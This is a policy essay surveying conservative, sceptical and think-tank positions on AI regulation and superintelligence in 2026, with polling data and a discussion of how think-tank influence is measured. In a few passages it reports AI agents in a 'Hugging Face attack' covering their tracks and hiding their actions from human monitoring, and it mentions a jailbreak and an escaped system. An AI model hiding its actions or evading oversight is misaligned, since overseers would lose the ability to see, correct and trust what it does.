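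Littlejohn would put the burden of proof on the innovator. He takes this principle from Richard Hooker, an Elizabethan theologian who defended the Church of England against Puritans who wanted to remake it. Hooker told them that anyone who wanted to abolish something already in force had to prove the case, as a plaintiff does. Littlejohn applies the principle whether or not AI is a new form of intelligent life. If it is, admitting it to human society needs an extraordinary justification. If it only imitates a person, as he believes, its designers have to explain why people should go along with the pretense.

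Littlejohn doesn't want to stop AI, and thinks the race would overwhelm anyone who tried. He wants it to arrive slowly enough for laws and customs to adapt, and quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that the rate of a change often matters as much as its direction. (Littlejohn calls Polanyi a great conservative, though he was a socialist.) Littlejohn therefore supports pacing, but for a broader reason than Amodei's. Amodei mainly wants time for alignment research, while Littlejohn would want a slowdown even if every model were perfectly aligned, because he doubts that society could absorb the change.

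Luke Nicastro came to a similar view in The American Conservative in the week after Amodei's essay. He argued that conservatives want to keep their institutions and way of life, and that few things threaten to change these faster than AI. He was suspicious of a company that issues warnings while preparing to sell its shares, and thought people should question its claims. But he called it reckless to dismiss them out of hand.

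Nicastro asks for humility rather than a particular law. He worries that by 2028 Republicans may have become the party of unlimited AI and Democrats the party of suspicion, after which neither side would listen to evidence. He counts Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis among the sceptics on the right, so he thinks there is still time for an argument, about a year and a half.

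### Two readings of Burke

Littlejohn thought the adviser was claiming the authority of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom many conservatives regard as their founder. Both versions of Burke recognize how little anyone can predict, but the adviser's Burke therefore waits for experience, while Littlejohn's refuses to gamble with things that are easy to break and hard to rebuild.

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) mostly supports Littlejohn. Burke attacked the revolutionaries for destroying institutions that worked because they had a theory about what would replace them. A company that expects its product to replace most human labour, and plans to fix the problems later, takes a similar gamble. But the adviser could answer that the revolutionaries used state power, while nobody is forced to buy a chatbot, and that a law against a machine that doesn't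 exist yet also rests on theory. Burke also opposed government interference in farm wages and the grain trade in 1795, even during a food shortage.

A closer parallel is Burke's treatment of the East India Company, a private business that had come to rule millions of people. In 1783, after about two years on a committee that collected evidence of abuses in India, he supported a bill to put the company under commissioners named by Parliament. He argued that the company's powers were a trust for which it had to answer. This fits the adviser's preference for acting on harm that has already happened, but not the idea of leaving a powerful company alone. Parliament also still had authority over the company when the committee finished its work. If superintelligence could take that authority away, the adviser's method would fail in the most important case.

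The two readings differ mainly over what counts as the innovation. Littlejohn applies the word to the technology, but a free-market reader could also apply it to a new federal department with power over every large model, or to a treaty under which foreign inspectors count American chips, since nobody has tried either. Hooker's rule would then put a burden of proof on supporters of a ban as well, and a heavier one for a permanent ban than for a slowdown that Congress could end.

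### Thayer's plan to spend the compute on medicine

Joel Thayer, a senior adviser on AI at the America First Policy Institute, made a proposal that might appeal to both camps in an autumn column for Townhall. He thinks developers should "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement and start curing disease". He cites an estimate that they use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to serve users. Thayer wants the president to bring them together for a second agreement, following the White House accord of September. Each developer would promise to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve users. Mark Zuckerberg had already made a similar pledge for Meta.

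Thayer also wants Trump to aim the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, at curing cancer before his term ends. Developers have committed $2.4 billion of compute to it. He expects sceptics to bring up Richard Nixon's war on cancer and Joe Biden's Cancer Moonshot, and replies that the bottleneck in biomedical research may now be computation instead of ideas.

His plan offers free-market readers a slowdown without a new agency or regulation, although some would object to a president telling companies how to use three quarters of their computers. It also meets part of Littlejohn's demand. Thayer asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Amodei wrote about its promise, and wants developers to show the public a benefit.

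The plan is weaker than it looks as a way of preventing recursive self-improvement. If a company now uses 60 per cent of its compute for everything except serving users, a cut to 25 per cent divides that amount by 2.4. If the company doubled its total compute every year, it would be back to the old amount in about 15 months. Thayer also sets no limit on how the company uses the remaining quarter, which could all go to automated AI research. Larsen and Dean's November proposal is stricter because it caps the research that makes models more capable.

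Thayer expects the evaluators "already embedded" under the first accord to check compliance, but the accord only requires companies to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. The medical deadline is even less realistic. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and clinical trials of a new cancer drug usually take longer than the time left, even if a computer finds the molecule quickly. The compute might still do more good in medical research than in another training run.

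### Heritage and the America First Policy Institute

Thayer was writing for himself. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, puts more emphasis on winning the AI race in its publications. Its *America First AI Agenda* (2025) calls for the United States to lead the world in developing and adopting AI "for human flourishing" and to balance innovation against American values and human dignity. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, the institute published a statement titled *America Must Win the AI Race and Protect National Security*.

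America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* argues that AI companies' incentives make them poor stewards of human flourishing. The guardrails it proposes include age verification, parental oversight of AI companions, antitrust enforcement against algorithmic collusion, and restrictions on AI from hostile countries. These address harms to families and markets, and none of them would slow the development of more capable models.

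The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, has published more than one view. Its director for technology, Bret Swanson, is close to the free-market side. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) says the ultimate threat is a centralised partnership between government and the big AI companies "under the guise of safety". He thinks competition, including from open models, is often the best regulation, and that two strong new Chinese models should shake Americans out of their fears.

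A month earlier, Swanson and Richards (2026) had set out the beginnings of a policy agenda in *Technology and the Human Person*. They expect AI to change the world more than computers, the internet, mobile technology and earlier breakthroughs in machine learning combined, but the Heritage Foundation, in its summary, cautions against an urgent temptation to propose "something—anything". The paper carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the foundation's views.

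Kriti Upadhyaya, a visiting fellow at Heritage, seems closer to Littlejohn. In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* (2026), she argues that economic and military incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, but that governments can still steer it. She thinks AI systems begin to resemble nuclear technology past certain thresholds. Few conservatives would leave nuclear technology to the market, so her comparison suggests much stricter controls than Swanson's.

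### Trump, Vance and "Super Intelligence"

Trump answered Amodei on Truth Social on Monday 14 September. He offered himself as the only guardrail AI needs and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (TheWrap, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). He called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. In another post he blamed the outcry on America's lead and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Business Today, *Don't kill the Golden Goose*). He also dismissed the danger as a hoax and called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

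The government had used some of that power in June against two of Anthropic's models, though only to control who could use them.

The White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed the government's vocabulary but not its policy. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times reports that he wanted to improve the public's opinion of AI, since 73 per cent of people in one poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

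The government now uses the word "superintelligence" for the software that answers questions about passports, and the new name may not help with public opinion. Thayer, who already writes "SI" in his column, cites a September poll in which most people, including most Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development.

Vice President JD Vance took the warnings more seriously than Trump did, but was just as unwilling to regulate. He told reporters on 14 September that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*). In an interview the same day, he said he saw no evidence that AGI would destroy human life and worried more about surveillance and inequality. He also opposed any arrangement shielding AI companies from antitrust law and letting them act like a cartel,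 according to Arvinte's *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea"* (2026).

His best-known remark came a few days later on the All-In Podcast, at a conference in Los Angeles. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told AI companies, advising them to "look inward" instead of asking for regulation (NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). He accepted that Amodei's fears were sincere. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* notes that this willingness to consider a real risk set him apart from the president.

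Vance, taken literally, was asking for more than Amodei, who wanted only to slow down. But Vance proposed no law to bind a company's rivals, so his advice has the same weakness as Howell's. He also complained that companies could not get the tools they needed to defend themselves against Anthropic's hacking models, though for part of June the government's own directive caused this.

The table compares the administration's statements with the nearest position among the institutes.

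| Administration | Nearest position | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: existing powers are enough | Basharzad: do nothing new yet | Trump relies on his own judgement, while Basharzad would wait for data |
| Trump: the danger is a hoax | Pethokoukis: "techno-panic" | Pethokoukis thinks superintelligence could come soon |
| Trump: stay ahead of China | America First Policy Institute: win the AI race | The institute also wants guardrails for families |
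| Order: AI is now "Super Intelligence" | America First Policy Institute: American leadership in AI | The institute's agenda also stresses limits on companies |
| Vance: look inward | Howell: look within | Vance also told companies to stop |
| Vance: no cartel | Swanson: no partnership between government and big AI companies | Swanson also stresses open models |

These similarities are not evidence that the institutes influenced the White House. Howell published her advice about a week after Vance gave his, and many conservatives are suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. At the end of September, Vance was still mocking the idea that AI would become Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he also warned that frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). Even Basharzad's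 test would allow the government to act on those risks, because they are already present.

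## Researchers who doubt that superintelligence should guide policy

Some researchers want governments to regulate AI but think superintelligence is the wrong thing to plan for. Most of them want more regulation than the free-market writers do. Some question whether AI will become superintelligent. Others expect it to change society too slowly to justify emergency powers, or think that talk of superintelligence mainly helps the companies that sell AI.

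### Carnegie's warning about hype in 2023

By September 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had spoken publicly about the threat of superintelligence and was preparing a global summit on AI safety. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023), a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, warned that leaders were relying on a disputed forecast. He pointed out that much of the urgency came from one trend, in which more data and compute had produced better models. Many trends in machine learning had been short-lived, and this one might end if developers ran out of good text or willing investors. He added that models still made up basic facts and that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off.

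O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to ask whether concern about superintelligence was taking resources from known problems, justifying costly policies or keeping people out of the debate. He complained that the voluntary commitments companies had just made to the White House covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they largely did not apply to products already on sale. He was wary of a new international agency and of licences to train models. He wanted the effort to go into privacy, fairness, civil rights and jobs, where computers and data had caused problems for decades.

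O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts have held up poorly. Investors kept funding AI, although GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* notes that companies now borrow much of the money. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. He credited AI's scientific discoveries to the people who had set up the problems, but Claude Mythos Preview has since found software flaws that people had missed for years. He was partly right that progress would need new methods. About a year later, developers began releasing models trained to reason through problems step by step.

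His worries about policy have proved more accurate. He feared that treating AI as a security issue would move decisions to bodies where civil society had no say. Intelligence officials now help run both the government's testing of models and Trump's AI task force. The export directive of June 2026 also showed how damaging restrictions can be. But officials seem to have issued it because of a jailbreak, so they might well have done the same if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

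### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect it to transform the economy over decades. "Normal" does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

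They expect slow change because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. Suppose a model learns to prepare company accounts as well as an accountant does. A software firm still has to build a product around it, auditors and tax authorities have to accept the results, and someone has to agree to pay for mistakes. Businesses then have to reorganise their staff. A better model speeds up few of these steps, so an impressive new model does not refute their view. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told readers who had come round to the view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it.

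These researchers want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, rather than plan for superintelligence. Resilience means having many defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, hospitals can keep backups, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. The aim of nonproliferation, by contrast, is to limit dangerous abilities to a few actors.

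The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but not of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are well known. They estimated that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, they argued, a government would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones, and might go on to control research.

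This argument is strong about abilities that already exist but weaker against limits on training more powerful models, because governments can track the chips developers need to train them.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider a policy more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June directive against Anthropic did all three. The Sanders and Casar ban would do the first two, but it would have to pass Congress. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos when it gave the maintainers of critical software access first.

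### The thesis after the incidents of 2026

The economic forecast has held up so far. In May 2026 American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. However, the forecast covers decades and has been tested for only one year.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a business before using AI. According to GZERO Media, Anthropic has disclosed that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships and that China used it to watch the Uyghur minority. For risks like these, Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on defenders keeping up with attackers.

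The incidents are hardest to reconcile with their belief that people can stay in control without a technical breakthrough. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) says follow-up analyses mostly blamed poor oversight and engineering, which companies can correct with known security practices. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but acknowledges that they covered their tracks. If a properly sealed test environment would have stopped them, the attack was a familiar kind of industrial accident. But human monitoring works less well when a system hides what it is doing, which electricity and the internet never did.

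Governments also hear about only some of the accidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes two other incidents involving OpenAI. One occurred in May 2026 at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prioritize reducing uncertainty.

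Narayanan has since added an important condition to the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said it was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, whereas the original essay had rejected both a fast takeoff and the need to plan for what might follow. He still says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats a valid worry.

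The exception is the event that most of the 2026 proposals are meant to prevent or prepare for, so the two sides now disagree largely about how likely it is. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor offered early evidence in *At a glance*, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. This evidence is useful for judging current agents but is little help in predicting what agents will be able to do in 2028. Companies could also speed up their research a great deal without automating all of it.

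*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The distinction helps to show what sceptics still deny. Someone can accept that AI will eventually do most AI research and still expect the economic effects to take decades. That person has good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment in 2028, but much less reason to ignore a developer that is about to automate its research.

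### The AI Now Institute's argument about power

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology*, part of a 2025 report, that these companies benefit when people believe AGI is close. It says the promise of AGI keeps investment going into data centres and makes present harms look small beside future benefits. Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people were not set up to solve climate change anyway. The goal of AGI is also vague. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, and Sam Altman has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as GZERO Media reports.

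AI Now argues that warnings of extinction, much like the promises, make flawed products seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China. It says the warnings also cause AI developers to be treated as authorities on work they have never done, so that nurses, for instance, have little say over how hospitals use AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly objects that political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union is focused on speculative future systems.

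The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that governments must directly confront the power of AI companies to make the industry accountable to the public. It proposes that workers and others affected by AI help decide whether and how to use it.

In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, says she wants officials to enforce existing laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection, including against executives. She also asks Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

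AI Now's technical claims have fared worst. It cited scholars who say that AI cannot create, only compress and remix what people have made. That is hard to reconcile with the flaws Mythos found, or with the models' results in Anthropic's study of safety research. AI Now also relied on a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may be right about scaling alone, but developers have also been changing their methods.

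The claim that frightening warnings strengthen the AI industry is partly right. Jacob Coxon's and Dario Amodei's warnings in September 2026 brought new support for legal limits on AI, which suggests that they were not a marketing campaign. However, the White House responded only with its voluntary accord. Khan compares such promises to Meta's self-governance, which began around 2018 and which she thinks was meant to forestall government scrutiny.

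Questioning either side's motives doesn't help a government estimate the risk. The companies have a financial interest in their warnings, but the warnings can still be true. Sceptics face suspicion about motives too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

The AI Now Institute has changed its position little. In November 2026 it summarised the view of its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommends established risk-assessment methods. In aviation and nuclear power, those methods usually require the maker to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. Applied strictly to frontier models, they would be much tougher than the White House accord.

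### Brookings scholars on existential risk

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution, a large think tank in Washington, published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, a collection that asked scholars from across its departments about the threat and what regulation it calls for. A year earlier, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* had welcomed world leaders' move away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit, arguing that resources were limited and other dangers were more urgent. It also said policymakers still needed to understand the threat. The Hugging Face attack was both an ordinary security failure and a small loss of control, which makes that order of priorities harder to apply.

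Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, focuses on who makes decisions about AI. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues that AI companies' choices must serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight, an objection that holds whether or not superintelligence is close.

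In the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan joined Thomas Wright to discuss the sceptics' question of whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. Darrell West and Bill Galston joined Wheeler on another podcast to discuss the current safety proposals.

### The case for preparing anyway

Supporters of preparation reply that governments do not have to settle the forecast before they act. *Radical Optionality* argues that building institutions able to govern transformative AI takes years, so a society that waits for proof will start too late. Fist and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their search for low-regret policies.

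Cheap measures can be worthwhile even to a sceptic. Fist and colleagues want $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, or $420 million over five years. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster in that time is only 1 per cent, and the centre's work cuts it to 0.9 per cent. The expected saving is $1 billion. If the chance were 0.5 per cent and the centre cut it by the same proportion, the expected saving would be $500 million, still more than the cost.

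But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy, and called them speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". Their objection weakens the case for a ban more than the case for a testing centre, which would also be useful against ordinary hackers.

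The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) borrows a method from national security that divides a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Limits on models reduce the threat, while resilience reduces vulnerability and consequence, so a government can work on both limits and resilience. Several measures make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives.

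| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is close |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Show which products and practices fail | Warn that developers are losing control |
| Independent testing | Checks companies' claims | Can reveal dangerous abilities early |
| Repairing common software | Protects hospitals and banks from criminals | Gives an escaped system fewer ways in |
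| Technical experts in government | Make officials less dependent on the companies | Can advise ministers in a crisis |

The Korea Times tells readers not to panic, but asks Congress to require confidential reports of dangerous capabilities and to fund alignment research. Researchers disagree about compute caps and bans. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But if it does not, resilience alone may not be enough.

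### Which politicians use the sceptical arguments

Trump is the most powerful person to dismiss the danger. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that when a journalist asked him in September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and turned to the danger of losing to China. A few days later he said that critics were raising things that "would never happen", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. JD Vance has described companies' requests for regulation as a Trojan horse, which resembles AI Now's suspicion of their motives.

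Neither man draws the researchers' conclusions. O'Shaughnessy feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would lead to extreme measures against China, and AI Now argues that the idea of a race has given the industry much of its power. Trump rejects the warnings but still treats AI development as a race.

AI Now has found more receptive audiences among Democrats and in local government. Staff member Aashna Agarwal testified to the New York City Council in October, and a colleague, Aya Ibrahim, discussed progressive priorities for the new Democratic Congress on a Lawfare podcast in November.

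## How far the reports changed policy, and who pays for them

Testifying to a city council or appearing on a podcast gives a think tank publicity, but it doesn't show that the think tank changed policy. The political scientist Donald Abelson argued in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002) that press mentions and appearances at hearings measure an institute's visibility, not its effect on decisions. Think tanks have good reason to blur the two, because donors want to know what their money achieved.

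### Why influence is hard to establish

A report can come out before a policy without causing it. In 1981 the Heritage Foundation published *Mandate for Leadership*, which made about 2,000 recommendations to Ronald Reagan's new administration. Heritage later claimed that the administration had adopted or begun about 60 per cent of them within a year. But Reagan had already campaigned for lower taxes and higher military spending, and would have pursued much of the list anyway. To measure Heritage's influence, a researcher would have to know what Reagan's officials would have done without the book.

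It can also be hard to tell which report changed a policy, because several people often recommend the same thing. The Institute for Progress and Dario Amodei had both asked for outside scrutiny of AI companies before the White House accord of September 2026 included a weak form of it. Officials' accounts of where an idea came from are not very reliable either. A minister may prefer to present an idea as the government's own, or may thank a think tank to please its supporters.

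Andrew Rich, in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), found that American institutes tend to have the most influence early on, when people are still deciding what the problem is. This early influence is the hardest to trace. If *AI 2027* led a few congressional aides to take recursive self-improvement seriously in 2025, it may have affected how they reacted to the Hugging Face attack a year later, though they might not remember that it did.

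John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how an old report can suddenly become useful. Kingdon described three things that develop largely separately: problems that attract officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. A crisis or an election can bring them together and open a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. Officials then use existing proposals because they have no time to write new ones.

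The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He thinks the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater after a worse incident, and that politicians would then need a message they could explain to voters, which he expects to be "ban superintelligence". If he is right, a crisis would help groups with a simple demand and a finished bill more than those with a 90-page scenario.

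In his Townhall column, Joel Thayer likewise traces the White House accord to the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Amodei's essay. Thayer advises a think tank, but he mentions no think tank report in his account.

### Four tests of influence

Evidence of influence can be sorted into four tests, from weakest to strongest:

1. An official read or praised the report. This shows that it reached someone with power, but politicians praise many things they never act on.
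2. An official cited it in a speech, hearing or government document. The official found it useful, though perhaps only to defend a decision already made.
3. Its text appears in a bill. Coincidence rarely explains matching sentences, but most bills fail.
4. A government adopted the measure for reasons traced to the report. The evidence might be drafting records, or consistent accounts from several officials who gain nothing by giving the credit away.

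The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, passes the first three tests. Bernie Sanders evidently read it, since his data centre bill quotes it in a non-binding section. In September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The statement may have influenced him, but so may the AI incidents of that summer. It fails the fourth test because no government has adopted a ban.

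The third test can be misleading when the sponsor has little power. For example, ControlAI drafted a whole bill that a British MP introduced, but the government rejected it the same day. By early December 2026, none of the main plans published in 2025 and 2026 had clearly passed the fourth test.

### Public opinion as a rival explanation

A government may also act because voters want it to, whatever think tanks recommend. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found in 1983 that when American opinion changed substantially, policy moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. In 2014 Page and Martin Gilens found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy once they accounted for the influence of wealthy people and organised interest groups. Public opinion is therefore a serious alternative explanation for policy changes that follow a think tank's report, although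 public support alone is not enough to pass a law.

American opinion of AI was negative well before Washington acted. In late July 2026, a YouGov poll of 1,559 adults for The Economist found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 64 per cent, from an AP-NORC poll in October. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came between the publication of the two polls. The pollsters used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a sudden change in opinion.

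Voters had also preferred safety to speed for at least a year. In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The firm had found much the same in March 2025. Opinion was so steady that it cannot by itself explain why the White House changed course in late September. Public attention and the approaching election better explain the timing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

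The accord gave voters only part of what they wanted. El Balad's Arabic-language report *استطلاع* says that in a Quinnipiac University poll published after the signing, 86 per cent of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. The accord includes independent assessment but no legal requirement. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either party handles AI better, so neither has gained much from the issue. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans in the midterms.

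### How the wording changes the result

The best evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies opinion on AI. The institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Support for the ban was therefore three times as high when the only alternative was no regulation.

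The second result is bad news for supporters of a ban, but the standards in that question included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. Researchers at MIRI argue that nobody knows how to build such guardrails for superintelligence. If they are right, voters chose an option that no government can offer. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, which is close to a conditional ban.

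Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 69 per cent of respondents agreed with a prohibition worded almost the same as the October statement. They had first chosen one statement from each of six pairs, and one of those statements began "AI must stay under human control". The prohibition question mentioned no downside of a ban. Even so, 24 per cent were unsure, compared with 13 or 14 per cent on the two general questions about human control just before it.

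Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about Sanders and Casar's plan as a whole. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats supported it. But the plan combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the poll did not measure support for the ban alone.

Support for a pause also falls when a poll offers a middle option. When Politico's pollster, Public First, asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, and 47 per cent chose that while 30 per cent chose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought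 the United States had to develop it faster than China.

Politico's headline figure, that 63 per cent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity, includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Blaze breaks the figure down into 17 per cent who thought destruction almost certain, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. The first two groups add up to 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who saw a "high risk" of extinction in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that poll.

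People may also support policies that conflict. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, describing the promised benefits and the risks before asking for opinions. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported that 73 per cent backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both. When people had to choose one position on superhuman AI, 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it.

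The most quoted figure on safety rules comes from a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, in which 80 per cent wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly. Public Citizen (2026) dates the survey to September 2025, before any of the events described here, yet Wiblin gave what seems to be the same figure after the midterms. The word "maintain" implies that rules already exist, and some respondents may have cared more about their data than about superintelligence.

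The table compares the main American results. The September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll is from Mousicos (2026), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Published September 2025; US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
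| Web panel survey for the Future of Life Institute | 19–20 February 2026; 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, for itself | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, for itself | Same survey | Temporary ban or mandatory standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
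| Data for Progress | Released 9 September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | Pause more advanced models or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Ipsos, for Reuters | Ended 20 September 2026; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
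| Bryson Gillette, for itself | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything"? | 58% oppose |
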